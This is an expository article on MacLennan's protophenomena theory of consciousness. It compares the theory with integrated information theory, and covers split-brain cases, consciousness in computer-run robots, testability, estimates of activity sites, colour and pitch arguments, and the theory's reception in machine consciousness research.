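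Exclusion sets the limits of a conscious system, since a set of units is conscious only if its φ is higher than that of every overlapping set. The same rule settles how finely to divide the system, for instance into single neurons or groups of neurons, because only the division with the highest φ counts. MacLennan has no such rule for identifying activity sites and leaves the matter to experiment. IIT's advantage is so far only theoretical. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that φ is not well defined for real physical systems, and report that nobody has computed it for one.

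In integrated information theory, the pattern of causes and effects within a conscious set of units gives the quality of the set's experience. Φ (big phi), the sum of the φ values of the pieces of this pattern, gives the amount of consciousness.

MacLennan's theory and IIT explain the quality of experience in similar ways. MacLennan attributes people's feeling that their bodies are spread out in space to the connections between neighbouring cells in the brain's maps. Barrett and colleagues describe similar work on IIT, in which a grid of connected units accounts for the felt extent of the visual field. Groups of neighbouring units overlap in the same pattern as the spots that a person can pick out in the field. But MacLennan's connections join elements that already have some subjectivity, whereas IIT holds that the experience is identical to the pattern of causes and effects, with no further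 ingredients.

IIT also has a panpsychist side. Barrett and colleagues say it fills space with separate patches that are conscious or proto-conscious, which sounds like panprotophenomenalism. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, however, a neuron in a conscious brain has no experience of its own, because it overlaps with a larger system that has a higher φ. Human experience therefore does not consist of the experiences of neurons, and the argument about subjects does not arise. Chalmers suggests reading IIT as a view on which a law of nature produces experience from certain physical arrangements. He thinks such views escape the combination problem but have trouble explaining how experience can have effects. MacLennan's protophenomena still exist when they form part of a mind, so he cannot escape the combination problem this way.

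### Dividing a brain gradually

The corpus callosum is a band of hundreds of millions of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Surgeons have cut it in some patients. MacLennan holds that the operation turns one consciousness into two, though some researchers dispute this. He takes the split as support for his theory, because cutting the fibres removes dependencies between protophenomena in the two halves.

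If a surgeon cut the fibres between the brain's hemispheres one at a time, MacLennan expects that the two sides would become less dependent on each other and one mind would gradually become two. He infers that the unity of consciousness is a matter of degree. Even after the operation the division is incomplete, because the brain stem still links the halves, and each half may also signal to the other by twitching the skin of the face. MacLennan says that the remaining connection differs only in degree from the one between two people who interact. He also suggests that an ordinary brain may contain several loosely connected consciousnesses, each of which seems unconscious to the others.

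Under the exclusion rule, by contrast, the number of minds would change with the cutting of a single fibre between the halves of the brain, though the contents of the experience might have been changing gradually until then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half has a φ of 10 by itself and the whole brain starts at 15. Each cut weakens the connection between the halves and lowers the φ of the whole. As long as it stays above 10, there is one consciousness, and neither half has its own. Once it drops below 10, the whole stops being conscious and each half becomes conscious separately.

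This makes MacLennan's account look more natural, since one fibre among hundreds of millions seems too small to create a second mind. Chalmers mentions a related oddity of the exclusion rule, that one of two systems with the same internal make-up could be conscious and the other not, because their surroundings differ. One half of the brain would be almost the same inside just before and after the switch, yet have its own consciousness only afterwards. Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to IIT, call exclusion a reasonable assumption but admit it is not obvious from introspection.

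It is hard to understand how a mind could be partly one and partly two. Albantakis and colleagues argue that anyone who tries to conceive of an experience that is not unified ends up conceiving of two unified experiences. Halfway through the operation, a patient might see a key on the left and a ring on the right. It seems that either someone sees the two together or nobody does. MacLennan has good grounds for saying that the dependencies weaken gradually, but that does not show that unity does too, because a gradual change can have a sudden result, as when cooling water freezes. He says he does not know whether the experimental evidence exists.

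### A robot controlled by an ordinary computer

The theories also seem to disagree about a robot whose brain is a conventional digital computer. Tononi and other supporters of IIT hold that such a computer would have little or no consciousness, whatever program it ran, because φ depends on how the machine's physical parts affect one another from one moment to the next. A program changes the states of the circuits but not their wiring, so even a perfect simulation of a human brain would not give the computer the brain's pattern of causes and effects. Barrett and colleagues therefore describe IIT as a non-computational theory, and stress that using an algorithm to calculate φ does not make consciousness itself an algorithm.

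Integrated information theory does not rule out a high φ in silicon. The all-silicon brain in Chalmers's thought experiment, which has one chip for each neuron, could have one if the chips affected one another as the neurons had. In a conventional computer, by contrast, a few shared circuits do the calculating for all the simulated neurons.

MacLennan's conditional argument about robots makes no exception for those that perform the functions of consciousness by running a program. If information spaces are activity sites, he would therefore consider such a robot highly likely to have experience.

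His theory may not support this conclusion. He holds that the dependencies among protophenomena correspond to physical dependencies among their sites. Suppose that the robot's program simulates two connected neurons and stores the voltage of each in a different part of the memory. These parts do not act on each other directly. The processor reads the number in one, does a calculation and writes the result in the other. If this indirect influence counts as a dependency, the program helps to determine how the protophenomena depend on one another, and the robot might have experiences like a person's. If only direct influence counts, the wiring determines the dependencies, and MacLennan's view of the robot would be close to that of IIT's supporters. His equations make each intensity depend on the recent intensities of others, which leaves time for a processor to act in between, but the sites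 he describes in the brain mostly affect one another through direct connections. He does not say in the 2007 article which kind of influence a mind requires.

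## Whether the theory can be tested, and who has used it

MacLennan describes most of the questions his theory leaves open as empirical, including which parts of the brain are activity sites and whether parts of a robot could be too. But the theory itself would make experiments on these questions difficult. A single protophenomenon is normally too small to notice, nobody has identified the sites, and the evidence about experience comes from whole people describing it.

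### What people can report

If an experimenter could switch off the activity site for one speck of red in someone's view of a tomato, that person would rarely notice, and would therefore give the same report whether or not protophenomena exist. MacLennan thinks trained observers could "perhaps in some cases" detect an isolated protophenomenon, but he does not describe such a case.

Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, argues that scientists can measure consciousness only through first-person reports. He is writing about consciousness research in general, and he counts as a report any behaviour that researchers interpret as a sign of what someone is experiencing, such as speech or answers to yes/no questions. Reports give only a coarse picture of experience, because experience changes several times a second, a sentence takes seconds to say, and describing an experience alters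 it. Gamez mentions a proposal to return the brain to the same state repeatedly and ask a different question each time. Even this would not make protophenomena measurable, because a person who answered one question per second about 10 billion elements would need more than 300 years, and could not pick out most of the elements anyway.

MacLennan hopes that training will help. He compares consciousness to the aperture of a camera. A photographer cannot photograph the aperture of the camera in use, but can learn about it by varying it and seeing how the images change in brightness and focus. Observers might likewise vary their experience, for example by concentrating on a single point in meditation, and learn to distinguish the features of consciousness from those of its contents. Such training could make reports more accurate, but it would not reveal differences too small for anyone to notice.

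Researchers also have to assume that every conscious state is available for report during an experiment. They often compare a brain that is conscious of something with one that is not, and Gamez, who makes this assumption, points out that the comparison is meaningless if the second brain is conscious but unable to say so. MacLennan's suggestion that an ordinary brain may contain several minds, some with little control over speech, conflicts with this assumption. His unnoticed background protophenomena may not conflict with it, since they do not amount to conscious states.

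MacLennan's account of the unconscious also makes unfavourable results easy to explain away. If researchers found strong activity in a part of the brain while the person reported no corresponding experience, MacLennan could say that the protophenomena there were too uncoordinated to form a phenomenon, or that they belonged to another mind in the same brain. He also suggests that axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, may contain no activity sites, so the activity might have been in the axons. Each explanation is reasonable by itself. But unless he specifies in advance where the sites are and how much coordination a phenomenon needs, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

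### The comparison with atoms

MacLennan answers the objection that nobody can observe protophenomena by saying that they are theoretical entities, as atoms were in the nineteenth century. He writes that physicists of that time disagreed about whether atoms existed but all agreed that atomic theory was scientifically valuable. The comparison shows that a theory can be worth pursuing even if nobody has observed its basic entities.

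The comparison with atomic theory is less helpful as a guide to the present evidence, because atomic theory led to measurements that scientists could check. Chemists used it to explain why a given weight of carbon combines with exactly twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, based on phenomena as different as radioactivity and the jiggling of tiny particles in water. The estimates roughly agreed, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if molecules did not exist.

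Protophenomena have no comparable support, although the theory suggests what it might look like. MacLennan holds that the number of activity sites limits the number of independent ways in which a person's experience can vary (its degrees of freedom). If psychologists could estimate the degrees of freedom from what people can tell apart, and the estimate matched a count of synapses or cell bodies, the match would be a little like Perrin's. But people notice only large coordinated groups of protophenomena, so this method would give a minimum at best.

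MacLennan also mentions quarks and strings as unobserved entities in present-day physics. Nobody has isolated a quark, but when physicists fire electrons at protons, the electrons scatter as they would if protons contained smaller particles. No experiment has given similar evidence for strings. In this respect, protophenomena are so far more like strings than like quarks or nineteenth-century atoms.

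### How many protophenomena there might be

The theory leaves open what the activity sites are, so nobody can say even roughly how many protophenomena a person has. MacLennan usually estimates 10 to 100 billion, a range that includes the brain's estimated 86 billion neurons. If each synapse were a site, there would be far more protophenomena.

It would be far smaller if the sites were patches of the brain's electromagnetic field, as work by the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden led MacLennan to consider. McFadden proposes that firing neurons create a field that in turn influences their firing, and that the conscious experience people can report belongs to the part of the field that affects the neurons controlling movement. To count the patches, MacLennan uses a result from the physicist Dennis Gabor, who proved in 1946 that a signal of limited extent and limited detail can carry only a limited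 number of independent values. For a flat sheet of area A with details no finer than r, the approximate number is:

N = A / r²

MacLennan takes the area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to be 2,200 square centimetres. With details of 1 millimetre (0.1 centimetres), N is 2,200 / 0.01, or 220,000. With details of 0.1 millimetres, N is 22 million. The table adds the common estimate for synapses, which MacLennan does not use.

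| Possible activity sites | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Synapses | 100 trillion or more |
| Neural sites, on MacLennan's estimate | 10 to 100 billion |
| Field patches at 0.1 mm resolution | 22 million |
| Field patches at 1 mm resolution | 220,000 |

The largest figure is more than 400 million times the smallest. The field proposal would also change what a protophenomenon is like. In MacLennan's simplest hypothesis, each protophenomenon has a single intensity, but a patch of the field has both an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in the cycle of a wave). He asks how amplitude and phase would affect experience differently, but does not answer the question.

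Experiments may have trouble separating these possibilities. Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don’t Think, About Consciousness*, argue that neuroscientists should look for the origin of consciousness in the electromagnetic field. They point out that neurons, synapses and nerve impulses all consist of electromagnetic fields down to the level of atoms, and that every measurement made to support a theory of consciousness is of the brain's electromagnetic properties. If they are right, neurons and the field are not separate things that researchers could measure one at a time. To test MacLennan's field proposal, researchers would need to change the large-scale pattern of the field without changing how the neurons fire. That would be hard if, as McFadden thinks, the field influences the firing. MacLennan allows that there could be sites in both the neurons and the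 field, and doubts that the technology yet exists to settle the matter.

Pribram and Cook disagree about where in a neuron the sites are, and this looks easier to test. Pribram associates consciousness with the graded activity in a neuron's dendrites, and Cook with its firing. Gamez describes how researchers could in principle find the physical correlate of an experience by considering every combination of candidate features. In his invented example, one experience occurs whenever features A and B are both present, regardless of features C and D, so A and B together are its correlate.

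To apply this method, researchers would need many neurons that had active dendrites but did not fire. The person should then have an experience if Pribram is right, but not if Cook is. However, neurons normally have to fire to affect the distant parts of the brain that control speech, so the person could not report an experience that occurred only in these neurons' dendrites. If the person reported nothing, the result would fit both views.

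### Pitch and colour

MacLennan's most developed empirical claims are that if someone's experiences of pitch or colour were reversed, the difference would be detectable. For pitch, he argues that low notes shade into rhythm and high notes do not, and he supports this with evidence about how the brain treats sound. Cells at different places in the auditory cortex respond to different high frequencies, but at about 5 vibrations per second and below, nerve impulses keep time with the sound wave, as they would with a drumbeat.

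He argues similarly that light and dark could not change places, because all colours look alike in the dark. For hues, he uses the standard finding that we experience yellow as the opposite of blue, and red as the opposite of green. There are seven ways to rearrange these four hues while keeping each opposite its partner. If yellow must stay in place because it is the brightest hue, blue must stay too, and the only possible change is to swap red and green.

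MacLennan's evidence is weakest for that exchange, since he relies mainly on Goethe's description of how red and green relate to yellow and blue. He also mentions that no single wavelength of light produces an unmixed red. But this concerns which light causes the experience, so it would not reveal the exchange. Someone with red and green exchanged would still need the same mixture of light to see the hue they had learned to call "red".

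Even if all these arguments succeed, they give little support to protophenomena specifically. The pitch argument relies on two facts, that low notes merge into rhythm and that the brain codes slow and fast vibrations differently, and on the assumption that experience follows neural structure. It does not require experience to have smallest parts, so a supporter of integrated information theory could accept it, and so could Chalmers. The same is true of MacLennan's example of referred pain, in which people feel pain from one part of the body in a distant part that is adjacent in the brain's map. This is evidence that the brain's maps shape where people feel things, but not that those feelings are made of protophenomena.

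Some of MacLennan's other predictions also follow from rival views. He expects animals with simpler nervous systems to have simpler experiences, but notes that Chalmers reached the same conclusion from his own principle about information. MacLennan also predicts that a mind would divide gradually during a split-brain operation. This distinguishes his theory from integrated information theory, though it concerns the connections between elements more than the elements themselves. His prediction that adults would gain new protophenomena if they grew new neurons containing activity sites is more distinctive, but a few extra protophenomena would be as hard to notice as a few missing ones.

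### The exchange with Stephen Palmer

MacLennan had defended his view of colour earlier, in a commentary on an article by the psychologist Stephen Palmer about how much scientists can learn about colour experience from its structure. Both appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1999. In the commentary, *Neurophenomenological constraints and pushing back the subjectivity barrier*, MacLennan (1999) argued that careful study of colour reveals further asymmetries that rule out undetectable exchanges. He turned to protophenomena only in the second part, which suggests that he too thought the colour argument could be made without them.

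He also dismissed arguments based on basic colour categories, the colour groupings that languages commonly name, as "weak". By 2007 he was citing research on the order in which languages acquire colour words to support his own analysis. This research supplemented Goethe's observations, but the change matters because the case against a red-green exchange has little other support.

In *On qualia, relations, and structure in color experience*, his response to the commentaries, Palmer (1999) defended the idea that experiences have intrinsic qualities. He also defended isomorphism, or sameness of structure, as a limit on what scientists can understand about colour experience. His abstract does not mention MacLennan or protophenomena, so it does not establish that he answered MacLennan's commentary directly. His position still conflicts with MacLennan's, because if experiences have intrinsic qualities,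 there is more to colour experiences than the relations among colours, as in the objection drawn from Chalmers. Finding an asymmetry between yellow and blue cannot settle that disagreement.

### An experiment on two other theories

Researchers have tested some theories of consciousness more directly. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of integrated information theory and of global workspace theory, published an experiment in *Nature*. The two sides had agreed in advance which results would count for or against each theory. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images, including faces and letters, for different lengths of time.

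Supporters of integrated information theory expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Supporters of global workspace theory expected a burst of activity in the front of the brain when the image disappeared, and this was mostly missing. Neither result refuted a theory outright, and nobody measured φ. But both sides had specified where and when to look in the brain. MacLennan could not have taken part in such a test without first choosing an activity site and saying how coordinated its activity must be.

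### Norman Cook's version

Cook did choose a site, the place where a neuron's firing begins. In work published between 2000 and 2002, he called the brief opening of the cell membrane there "the single-cell protophenomenon". He assigned cognition, meaning information processing, to the dendrites. MacLennan explains that, in this proposal, protophenomena form phenomena when neurons fire in synchrony. Cook added that the strength of a feeling depends on how many neurons take part.

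Cook's version is easier to test than MacLennan's because researchers can record synchronous firing. But it has difficulty explaining generalised epileptic seizures, in which enormous numbers of neurons fire together, yet the person usually loses consciousness. Cook could reply that the firing must also have the right structure, as MacLennan requires, but then the strength of feeling would no longer depend only on the number of neurons.

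Cook's use of the word "protophenomenon" is the clearest sign that someone other than MacLennan was working with a similar idea. The word alone does not show that Cook took the idea from MacLennan, since Chalmers was using the related term "protophenomenal" by 1996. Cook certainly influenced MacLennan, who adopted Cook's proposal as one of his possible answers about activity sites.

### Use by researchers on machine consciousness

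The theory appears to have had little influence on robotics. In May 2026, Crossref, a database in which publishers register their articles and reference lists, listed four citations of MacLennan's 2005 robotics paper. The true number may be higher, because Crossref misses citations in works whose publishers did not register their references, including many books and technical reports. The figure also excludes citations of his 1996 and 2007 articles, and it does not distinguish works that used the theory from those that only mentioned it.

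Broad surveys would be better evidence of the theory's standing. Gamez's 2008 and James Reggia's 2013 surveys of machine consciousness, and Robert Lawrence Kuhn's 2024 catalogue of theories of consciousness, still need to be checked for any discussion of MacLennan.

In an influential 2023 project, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a list of features that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. They took the features from several scientific theories, including global workspace theory, but none from protophenomena theory. They assumed for the project that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, and left out integrated information theory because it conflicts with that assumption. MacLennan's theory would have been hard to include because nobody has yet identified the property that gives a neuron its protophenomenon, so nobody can check whether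 a machine's parts have it.

The way neuroscientists work may also have reduced interest in the theory. Kitchener and Hales think most neuroscientists ignore the question of how the brain generates consciousness. Those who study consciousness mostly look for brain activity that accompanies people's reports, which Kitchener and Hales call "a highly curated form of hearsay evidence". These researchers have little to look for in a theory about elements that people cannot report.

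Robot designers need the theory even less. MacLennan separates the functions of consciousness, such as deliberate control and awareness of one's own body, from the hard problem, and says that building these functions into robots raises no great unsolved philosophical problems. An engineer who wanted a robot to walk carefully on ice could follow his advice about deliberate control without deciding whether protophenomena exist.
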